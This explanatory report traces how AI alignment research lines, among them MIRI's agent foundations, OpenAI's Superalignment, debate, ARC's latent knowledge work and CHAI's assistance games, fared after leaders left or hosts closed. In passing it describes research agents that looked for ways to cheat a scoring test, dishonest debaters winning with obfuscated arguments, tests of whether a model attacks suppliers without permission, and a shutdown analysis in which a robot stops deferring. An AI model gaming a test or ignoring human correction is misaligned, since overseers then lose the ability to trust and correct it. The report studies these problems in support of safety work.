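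MIRI did end up handling money for at least one of these researchers, which is roughly what it had declined to do for the team as a whole. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) included $103,000 for Eisenstat's research, through MIRI and another charity, Ashgro. In the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), evaluators recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme, half of it through MIRI.

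### Demski's search for money

By early August 2024, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month, but his research had been disrupted for several months before he left MIRI. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's removal, and then on grant applications and job hunting.

People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same research, and he agreed. His main programme, tiling, looks for conditions under which a useful property survives each time an AI rewrites itself, even if everything else about the AI changes. For example, an AI that never deceives its users might get the chance to rewrite itself as something more intelligent. It couldn't predict everything the new version would do, so it would have to find general reasons to trust that the new version would be honest too. Demski also hoped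 to apply the results to the question of when people can trust AI.

He set up a page on Patreon, a site where supporters make monthly payments, because he preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. Readers liked the idea but soon saw that raising enough money would be hard. The highest tier was apparently $50 a month at first, and one commenter suggested $10,000 a month as a researcher's pay. That would take 200 supporters at the top tier, a lot for such a specialised subject. Someone soon signed up for $500 a month.

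Demski later sought funding on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. By then he had four motivations for tiling instead of two, according to Manifund's *understanding trust*. The new ones were to learn whether an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions and what tiling might reveal about rational decision-making in general.

Demski spent part of his 2025 funding on passing the research on to others. In spring 2025 he ran an AI Safety Camp project with four newcomers. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote a paper with him, according to his *understanding trust project update*, and the weekly meetings continued after the camp. He recorded most of the meetings to post as videos, but admitted that he was bad at doing so. The project was still a more deliberate attempt to bring in newcomers than most independent researchers manage, and he ran it with much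 less secure funding than he'd had at MIRI.

### AFFINE

Outside supporters tried to give the team a new organisation to work in, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed no grant to AFFINE in 2024, but in 2025 its evaluators recommended $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The total of $244,000 would pay two researchers $10,000 a month each for a year, leaving $4,000 to run the organisation.

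In the same round, the evaluators recommended more than twice as much for Eisenstat alone. Eisenstat's programme and AFFINE together accounted for $837,000, about 2.4% of the $34.33 million recommended that year. Funding for agent foundations was available, but much of it came a year after the team had left MIRI, too late to keep the group together, and most of it was for one person's programme.

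MATS listed Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE, so at least one former team member had a position at the new organisation. AFFINE also turned to training newcomers, and its first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague. *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* listed among the mentors Demski and Rapoport, who had joined Demski's project as a newcomer a year earlier.

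Thirty people took part. The organisers wanted them to spend the month on the deepest confusions in alignment, without worrying about producing anything. *affine a retrospective* describes this as surprisingly hard to arrange. Participants assumed that somebody was secretly judging their output, and one recalled that halfway through, the organisers called everyone together to tell them to stop. A month later, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether any of them will take up agent foundations, since people would probably rate a good month in a Bohemian chateau highly anyway.

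In Manifund's *affine event prep*, AFFINE's three core organisers asked for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they planned a second seminar and a longer fellowship. One of them was Julia Persson, whom the 2024 inventory had listed under QACI. The organisers hoped eventually to build a hub that would support several research organisations, much closer to the original idea of a home.

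### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to automate alignment research, hired part of the old team in 2026, about two years after they left MIRI. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined along with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen explained in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Their projects include building on Demski's work on trust, studying what concepts are, and looking for better foundations for game theory. They planned to recruit more experienced researchers first, then interns and junior staff.

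Gillen thinks this research is unlikely to be very useful if someone builds superintelligent AI soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it is generally a higher priority than technical safety work. MIRI's leaders held similar views when they let the team go, but Gillen still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what people would need to know. They disagree mostly about whether an organisation whose first priority is a halt should also fund research that would matter most if the halt succeeded.

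AI could also change how long the research takes. The team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up its work, though Gillen wasn't sure how much it would help. Demski has since been more enthusiastic. AFFINE's organisers quoted him as saying that with Claude 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way that was new to him. If theorists can now do several years' work in one, MIRI's leaders may have been too pessimistic in 2024 about what agent foundations could achieve in the time left. But the same systems speed up everyone trying to build more powerful AI. AFFINE's organisers thought AI would be much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding the right ones, and finding them is a large part of agent foundations.

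Gillen had worried that Resolution's focus on automation might lead it to make AI more capable in general. His best guess was that it would use only existing systems, but he said that joining did not mean he endorsed everything else it did.

### How much the host mattered

MIRI probably kept agent foundations going for longer than grants to individuals would have. It paid people to do abstract mathematics for about eleven years, through changes of direction in 2017 and 2020. It also replaced and added researchers. Of the six researchers Soares named for agent foundations in 2016, only Demski and Garrabrant are on the team at Resolution, while Eisenstat joined MIRI in 2017. By contrast, most one-person entries in the 2023 inventory soon went dormant.

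MIRI hosted both agendas and planned to give the machine learning agenda about half of its research effort, but that agenda didn't last. Its leader found the problems unrewarding, and MIRI wanted to try other things. An institution can fund a successor without finding anyone who wants the job. Agent foundations lasted partly because its researchers kept getting results that raised new questions.

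Despite its long history at MIRI, the team also depended on the support of Soares and Yudkowsky. When those two lost confidence in it, that was enough to end it, even though the researchers wanted to continue. The researchers all lost their jobs at once, which probably wouldn't have happened if each had had a separate grant.

Research on agent foundations continued after MIRI's change of mind. Demski drafted a paper in 2024 and was teaching newcomers the following spring, and Kosoy's work carried on separately. But the group itself nearly ended, and with it the chance for its members to work through problems together every day. It is unclear whether the group would have re-formed without Resolution, because AFFINE had raised too little to employ them all.

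Mostly the same people revived the group, so the revival is a weak example of a successful handover. They already knew what the old results were for and which approaches had failed, so they didn't have to work this out from the papers. An outsider restarting the work in 2026 would have had a much harder time. Hsia and Rapoport are better evidence that the knowledge can spread, though they learned it from Demski in weekly meetings, while he was still there to answer questions.

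## Company and government teams that lost their leaders

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case in which a company did not cover the work of safety researchers who left. Large companies and governments have more money and staff than MIRI, where two people's loss of confidence could end a team, so they should find it easier to replace a departing leader. Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), expects companies to cover at least part of the work. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he urged many of their safety researchers to leave for governments or nonprofits, partly because the company would probably "pick up the slack".

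### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team never got close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when the team ended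 after ten months. Because the promise was so vague, the team had little basis for challenging managers' refusals.

Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power, Kahn's sources said. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team had in practice lost one of its leaders six months before he formally left in May 2024. Most of the sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after the failed firing, but one said the problems went back to the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever's influence hadn't been enough to prevent them.

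Leike resigned within days of Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

OpenAI could have appointed a new leader, but it also wanted a different kind of research. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future models. A successor would have inherited a team whose original purpose had lost the support of senior leadership, much as a successor at MIRI would have.

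More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most valuable work as well as people. By August, he estimated, only about 16 remained. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of them. His estimate is rough because he was no longer at the company. The 30 people he counted were not the same group as the 25 whom OpenAI had reassigned.

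Losing nearly half the staff in a few months would badly damage most research teams. But the researchers who left OpenAI did not necessarily leave the field, and some who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The company still had several safety teams, including one called Alignment, and was planning another to study misalignment.

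### Weak-to-strong generalization

One of the team's research threads survived, mostly at a competitor. In December 2023 the team published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which uses two current models to simulate the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. Researchers train a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker model, which gets some of the labels wrong. They hope the strong model will draw on its existing capabilities and outperform the weaker one, instead of learning to copy its mistakes.

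The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when researchers train it on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels. In the original experiments, OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. With the best method, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its teacher but well below its own ability.

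At least five of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, Burns and Kirchner went to Anthropic. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao stayed, but they appear in Arb Research's 2025 list under a different topic, checking models' written reasoning for signs of danger.

In 2025 Leike and Burns worked with Jiaxin Wen and others on a closely related problem, getting a model to use what it knows without any labels from people. By April 2026, researchers at Anthropic had taken the next step and given AI agents the job of researching weak-to-strong supervision (Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 two small open models, a set of chatbot answers to compare, and access to a server that scored their attempts. The agents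 proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did better when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few popular ideas, a problem that human research fields also have.

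The result is impressive, but it depended heavily on the test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. In the mathematics test, for instance, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak model.

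In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, still automated research but no longer studied how a weak teacher could train a stronger student. The researchers set similar agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery, and paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people couldn't revise theirs.

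| Date | Work | Main host | Authors who had worked on the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Original experiments | OpenAI | All 12 |
| 2025 | Using a model's knowledge without labels | Anthropic | Burns, Leike |
| April 2026 | AI agents study weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic | Kirchner, Leike |
| August 2026 | AI agents reduce ten known faults | Anthropic | Kirchner |

Wen worked on all three later projects but not on the original paper. When the work moved to Anthropic, Wen learned the subject alongside people who had started it, and could probably continue without them. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supported part of the 2026 work, helped make this possible.

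Weak-to-strong generalization was also unusually easy for new researchers to take over. The problem has a numerical score, so a newcomer can tell whether a change has helped without asking its inventors. Wen and colleagues published their code, data and test environment, and used models that are open to anyone. A successor would still need experience to judge whether a high score means much for supervising superhuman AI. OpenAI may also have continued some of the work privately.

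### Debate at OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In a debate, two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short arguments. A person judges which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone. If one system says a long computer program is secure, the other can point to a single faulty line, and the judge only has to check that line.

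The proposal's central assumption was that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Irving and his co-authors proved that, in an idealised debate between perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle a much wider class of questions (PSPACE) than by checking a single system's argument (NP). Real debaters aren't perfect, so researchers still had to find out how they would behave.

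Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people playing both AI systems. In experiments that Irving described to 80,000 Hours, two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who hadn't seen the background material. Barnes kept finding ways for the dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake, but the dishonest debater would reply that an honest opponent should be able to point to it.

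If exactly one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the honest debater has no idea which, a random guess will find it one time in 1,000. The judge will usually see a plausible argument with no specific objection. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving expects it to threaten any method in which AI helps people supervise stronger AI, including iterated amplification, and said in 2026 that nobody had a good solution.

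Barnes and Christiano published a description of the problem in late 2020, after Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. The experiments had continued without him, but they depended on Barnes and Christiano, who also left soon afterwards. Barnes went on to found METR, which measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI appears to have done much less work on debate after the two left, though it continued to research other methods of supervising AI.

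Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recalled in *Why I joined AISI*. He left in December 2023 and started at AISI the following April. Research on debate continued at DeepMind without him. In July 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues there tested debates between strong language models, with weaker ones as judges. Judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single AI assigned to defend one answer, right or wrong. Debate helped less consistently when compared with letting the judge answer alone, and it worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

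Arb Research still listed Kenton at Google DeepMind in 2025, along with Jonah Brown-Cohen, a theorist who had also worked on debate. That year Brown-Cohen, his colleague Georgios Piliouras and Irving published a new form of debate that avoids obfuscated arguments under certain mathematical assumptions. Irving was at AISI by then, so work on the theory continued at both AISI and DeepMind. This is the best example so far of an employer continuing a line of research after its leader left, and it was possible because several people at DeepMind already knew the subject and wanted to continue.

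Irving said in 2026 that he hadn't fully understood the obfuscated arguments problem until a couple of years earlier, even though someone he had hired discovered it at OpenAI. He could keep returning to the problem because he worked on the same question under three employers. A new team leader with the same papers might have treated it as one objection among many.

### The UK Alignment Team

When Irving joined AISI, he expected to put technical safety research aside and advise on policy. He thought then that most of the safety research he cared about needed an AI company's models and computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this a "bad take" and said there was far more room for independent research than he had realised. By mid-2025 the institute was hiring for a new alignment team. Irving led the team's research, according to an AISI job advertisement, but by the end of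 his time there he spent about 80% of his time on broader advice across the institute.

The team also ran the Alignment Project, which funded outside researchers. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* first described it as a £15 million fund. It had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced grants for 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other supporters included Microsoft and Anthropic. The average grant was about £450,000, far more than most independent researchers had ever received.

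Irving left in 2026 because his partner wanted to return to the United States, and he agreed to remain an adviser. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of the Alignment Team joined him at his new organisation, Resolution. AISI therefore lost much of a team at once, which is harder to manage than replacing one person. This makes the case less useful as a test of how losing a leader affects research, even though Irving's reason for leaving had nothing to do with the work.

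Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI found it much harder to hire experienced researchers than talented junior ones, and in his farewell essay he invited people to apply for his job. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the institute also changed its director that August.

The grant programme soon stalled. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* had said a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. The delay could be due to the team's departure, since its members had helped grantees shape their projects and were supposed to keep advising them, or equally to a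 change of budget or priorities under the new director.

The first round of grants may be the team's most durable work, because it gave more than 60 projects money that didn't depend on Irving staying. Resolution gives the fund's size as £30 million, a little above the official figure. Some of the funded researchers will move on when their grants end, but others may continue, and they work at enough different places that no single departure could stop them all.

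It is less clear what happened to the team's own research. The August version of the grant page still offered help from an Alignment Team, so AISI may have rebuilt the team or not updated the page. AISI's Red Team kept publishing alignment tests on the institute's blog, including one in September 2026 on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software suppliers without permission. No posts on the blog carried an Alignment Team label, but none had before the departures either. Testing whether a model misbehaves is also a different research thread from proving when a debate between models would be safe. AISI has continued the testing, but Irving and his colleagues took much of the debate work with them.

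### Resolution

The researchers from AISI founded Resolution in mid-2026 with people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. The Timaeus founders included Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured university post to work on the subject, and Jesse Hoogland. The group first called the organisation Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it two weeks after the launch because a friend of theirs had just started a company with the same name.

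They combined the groups partly because each had something the other needed. Timaeus's work might show when during training a small change would most influence a model, but not what the change should be. Debate and similar methods might help people decide what to change, but researchers would first have to know whether training could produce the honest behaviour that the theory predicts. Resolution argued that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have very few chances to learn from each other.

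Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving made the decision six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is more than 600 times what evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AFFINE in 2025. At launch, before announcing the grant, the founders were aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. The staff now include several former MIRI theorists.

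Resolution gives its research directors substantial control over what their groups study, whom they hire and how they work. The founders wanted to keep the focus of small teams while sharing engineers, security and computing power. This arrangement should protect a research thread better than MIRI's did, since a director can hire a second person who understands the work before anyone leaves. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't want to move all the money to one promising approach at the last minute. He thought more spending on one area would soon bring smaller returns, and that researchers need to know they won't suddenly lose their support.

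A research thread at Resolution could still lose support. All the directors report to Irving, and Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder. If either lost confidence in an approach, its researchers might have nowhere else to pursue it, because many of the field's few experienced theorists would already work at Resolution. The founders hope to raise money elsewhere once they have results, which would end the reliance on a single funder.

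Succession could be a problem too. Resolution mostly wants people who need little mentoring, and its founders acknowledged that recruiting experienced researchers could leave fewer people to train newcomers elsewhere. They plan to work with organisations that train newcomers and have set aside a small part of the grant to fund others. This division of labour may be sensible for a few years, but someone has to learn the old work while the people who did it are still around.

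### Why the founders stayed independent

The founders decided against joining an AI company, though it would have given them easier access to the most advanced models. This was partly because Resolution thought it would be easier to speak out loudly from outside if they discovered that alignment was much harder than people hoped. They also thought safety research at companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Someone who joined a company to pursue a different approach might still get drawn into urgent work on current models.

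Irving gave several possible reasons for this. Companies are the best place for research that needs full access to the latest models, so their staff can come to see that research as the important part of the field. He also blamed company culture and some groupthink. He told 80,000 Hours that because experiments have produced better AI for decades, researchers at companies naturally expect experiments to solve alignment too. They have said they want to do more theory, but by his account they hardly do any.

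Irving distrusts that confidence partly because of an experience at DeepMind. Around 2022 his colleagues trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did so fairly well. But when they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. He fears that good behaviour could similarly fail to carry over when AI moves from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and that experiments on today's models might give no warning.

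Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, responded sympathetically in *Import AI 461*. He wrote that today's systems still fail in surprising ways, but that this is roughly fine because companies have learned to monitor the failures and work on them. He agreed that the world would need better methods before AI starts to build its own successors, and valued an independent organisation that could raise the alarm. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had said when the company gave money to the Alignment Project in February that the hardest problems needed independent teams to test different assumptions.

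Neither of them defended the range of research at companies. The best defence is probably Altman and Brockman's 2024 argument that developers learn what makes AI safe by building it, testing it and correcting what goes wrong. If future failures resemble present ones, a company would be right to put most of its staff on experiments. Sparrow is a reason to doubt that future failures will be similar, but modern models generalise much better than Sparrow did, and Irving accepts that generalisation improves as models become more capable.

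The claim about "too few total bets" also depends on how one counts. Arb Research's 2025 inventory listed company staff studying models' internals, their written reasoning, their personalities and how to contain them if they are misaligned. Those are quite different questions, so the claim seems unfair if each counts as a separate bet. It is much more accurate about theory, which companies rarely work on. Google DeepMind's small amount of work on debate is one of the few exceptions. The number of theory bets matters more to a theorist deciding where a thread would be safest, because a colleague who studies neurons can't easily take over a proof.

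### Two changes in early 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI. OpenAI moved the members to other parts of the company and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam could continue to study how AI might change society in that role, so some of the work may have moved with him. Less technical research was lost than when the Superalignment team ended, because Mission Alignment had no comparable research thread to abandon.

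Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same month. In a public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril and said it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions. Sharma planned to write and perhaps study poetry, so both the company and the field lost a researcher.

Sharma's best-known research was on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that work continued. Six months later, Chen and colleagues included sycophancy among their ten faults and cited a 2023 paper that Sharma had led. They also worked on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, which Sharma had also studied. AISI published its own sycophancy study in April, on how the wording of a question affects the answer.

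Other researchers could easily take over the work on sycophancy because several groups already had ways to measure it. Sharma's newest research, on how relying on AI assistants might distort people's judgement, was less established. Anthropic could learn little about that question from a sycophancy benchmark, so the research would need someone who wanted to continue it.

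## Nonprofits and university groups after a founder leaves or a host closes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work, already had people who wanted to continue when its founder, Paul Christiano, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jacob Hilton ran ARC in his absence, and MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists him as executive director. Christiano has since returned, and ARC now lists him as executive director again, with Hilton among its four other full-time researchers.

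### From latent knowledge to formal explanations at ARC

ARC became known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, with cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to be there. People can grade the model's answers about the diamond only by watching the footage. So a model that reports what really happened will get the same grades as one that reports what a viewer would believe, except when the footage is misleading, and people can't grade those cases.

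In late 2022 ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks at how the model reaches its prediction. Normally the model predicts footage of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. With a formal explanation of that normal process, researchers could flag cases where the model makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as tampering.

The hard part was then finding the explanations. A program would read them and use them to predict what the network does, so they needn't make sense to a person, and one might be as long as the network it explains. ARC illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone testing the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ tries to see the catastrophe once, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability from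 a few million tries and multiply the three.

In 2025 ARC made this a specific target. An estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same time, and it mustn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program answers +1 or −1 on each of 1,000 inputs, with no known reason to favour either, and gives +1 on the 100 that someone checks. Sampling would put its average answer at 1. ARC's kind of estimator would put it at 100/1,000, or 0.1, because it counts the unchecked inputs as zero until it has a reason not to.

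Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, wrote that year that conceptual progress was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. In 2026 ARC published a method for estimating the average output of a randomly generated network without running it, and for wide networks it beat sampling. Random networks haven't learned anything, though, and Mike Winer wrote in an overview for ARC that the team didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that training creates. He said that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". In an earlier test on small language models, a method from ARC estimated the chance of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs that cause them.

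The work on explanations is clearly continuous, since the 2025 target grew out of a 2022 paper on how to reason from unproved assumptions of independence. The work on latent knowledge is harder to call continuous. By 2024 ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its original report on the problem, and Winer described anomaly detection, the main link back to that work, as "mostly on the back burner". He couldn't say how it would work, and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. ARC still calls explanations the most promising approach to the agenda in that report, so "absorbed" is probably the best label for the latent knowledge work. Someone matching names would miss this connection, because an outside inventory page, *Heuristic explanations*, mentions latent knowledge only as a related topic.

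The change began while Christiano was in charge, so his departure can't explain it. The work since he left is good evidence that a small team can narrow a founder's question and make progress on it without the founder leading, but it isn't a clean test, because Christiano co-authored the 2026 paper. His attention is still divided. He advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his website, and he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. ARC may need Hilton to be able to run it for some time yet.

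Parts of the work would be fairly easy to hand over. Winer thinks ARC can give academics separate estimation problems about the kinds of function they already know, but that the problem of real-world data still requires too much background. ARC has opened one of the estimation problems to the public in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has published a critical account of the obstacles in its agenda. A successor could learn much more from that account than from the little MIRI released about its failed private project.

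### Assistance games at Berkeley

University groups regularly lose people because students graduate, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has kept one line of work going for about a decade. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

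A year later the same four researchers used a simple version to study shutdown. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one, proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by letting the person decide.

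This depends on the person deciding well. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better to ignore anyone who is wrong more than 40% of the time. Ryan Carey, one of the researchers MIRI had expected to work on its machine learning agenda, described a more serious weakness in 2017. If the robot starts with assumptions that rule out what the person wants, it can become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring.

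Hadfield-Menell went on to lead an alignment group at MIT. Rohin Shah, another CHAI student, joined DeepMind after arguing that assistance has advantages over learning a reward first and then acting on it. For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very simple environments, because a robot that considers everything a person might want soon has too many possibilities to plan with.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues made the games much larger in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. It uses a neural network to predict what the person will do and which blocks belong in the design, then searches ahead for helpful moves. It did better than assistants trained by a standard trial-and-error method or by imitation, and people needed fewer actions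 to finish with its help.

Laidlaw was a newer student, while Russell and Dragan had co-written both the first paper and this one. Universities usually avoid the loss that Naur described because supervisors stay long enough to teach several generations of students the reasons behind the work. CHAI's record is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if the supervisors left, and Dragan has already taken a post leading safety research at Google DeepMind. The idea's survival also doesn't mean it has spread far. AI companies mostly train their assistants on ratings of answers and on tasks with checkable results, and Laidlaw and colleagues were still presenting assistance games as an alternative.

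### Factored cognition and Elicit

Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, began with research and later turned to building a product. It studied whether people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small ones for separate people, each of whom sees only a little of the context, an approach researchers call factored cognition. Factored cognition matters for alignment because iterated amplification assumes that something like it works. If it does, people could check an AI's reasoning one small piece at a time.

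Ought tested this with human participants in 2018 and 2019. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Together the participants caught some of the arguments for false claims, because at least one step looked implausible. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought's researchers called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps, because errors compound across steps. If each participant is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a group will judge all five steps of an argument correctly only 59% of the time.

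Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and began to build Elicit, first as a tool for forecasters and later as a research assistant. Elicit still split up questions. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might ask a small model whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. In August 2022 someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit. Ought first replied "Outside of Elicit, not sure", then named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

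One of them, Sam Bowman, co-authored *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic. It found that when a language model answered parts of a question separately, the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer more accurately than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. This is close to Ought's question, with copies of a model in place of the participants.

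In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which became a separate company with $9 million in funding. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors. The announcement is still the newest post on Ought's website.

Ought had argued that it needed users who cared about good reasoning and that a product would give it faster feedback. By 2022 about 10,000 people a month were using Elicit, so the move wasn't obviously a mistake. But customers pay for reliable answers about papers, and a company has little reason to run experiments on when splitting up a question goes wrong. The company kept the technique and the staff, but the original experiments stopped. "Absorbed" is an accurate description, though it makes the outcome sound better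 than it was for someone who wanted those experiments finished.

Ought's code and its tutorial on factored cognition are still public. In 2022, a programmer asked why Ought's staff had abandoned Ergo, a software library for forecasting. The staff responded with a rare explicit offer of a handover. They said that anyone could reuse the code, and offered a few hours of conversation if a successor gained at least five regular users. Such a conversation takes little time and can pass on some of what the code doesn't record, but under this condition newcomers get no advice at the beginning, when they may need it most.

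### What outlived the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had about 40 staff at its peak, closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. It had been losing researchers since 2020. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames the university's philosophy faculty, which in 2020 stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. A large part of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent, so FHI wasn't short of money. Sandberg worked there for most of its history and doesn't claim to be neutral, but he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

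| Line of work at FHI | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The team left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI |
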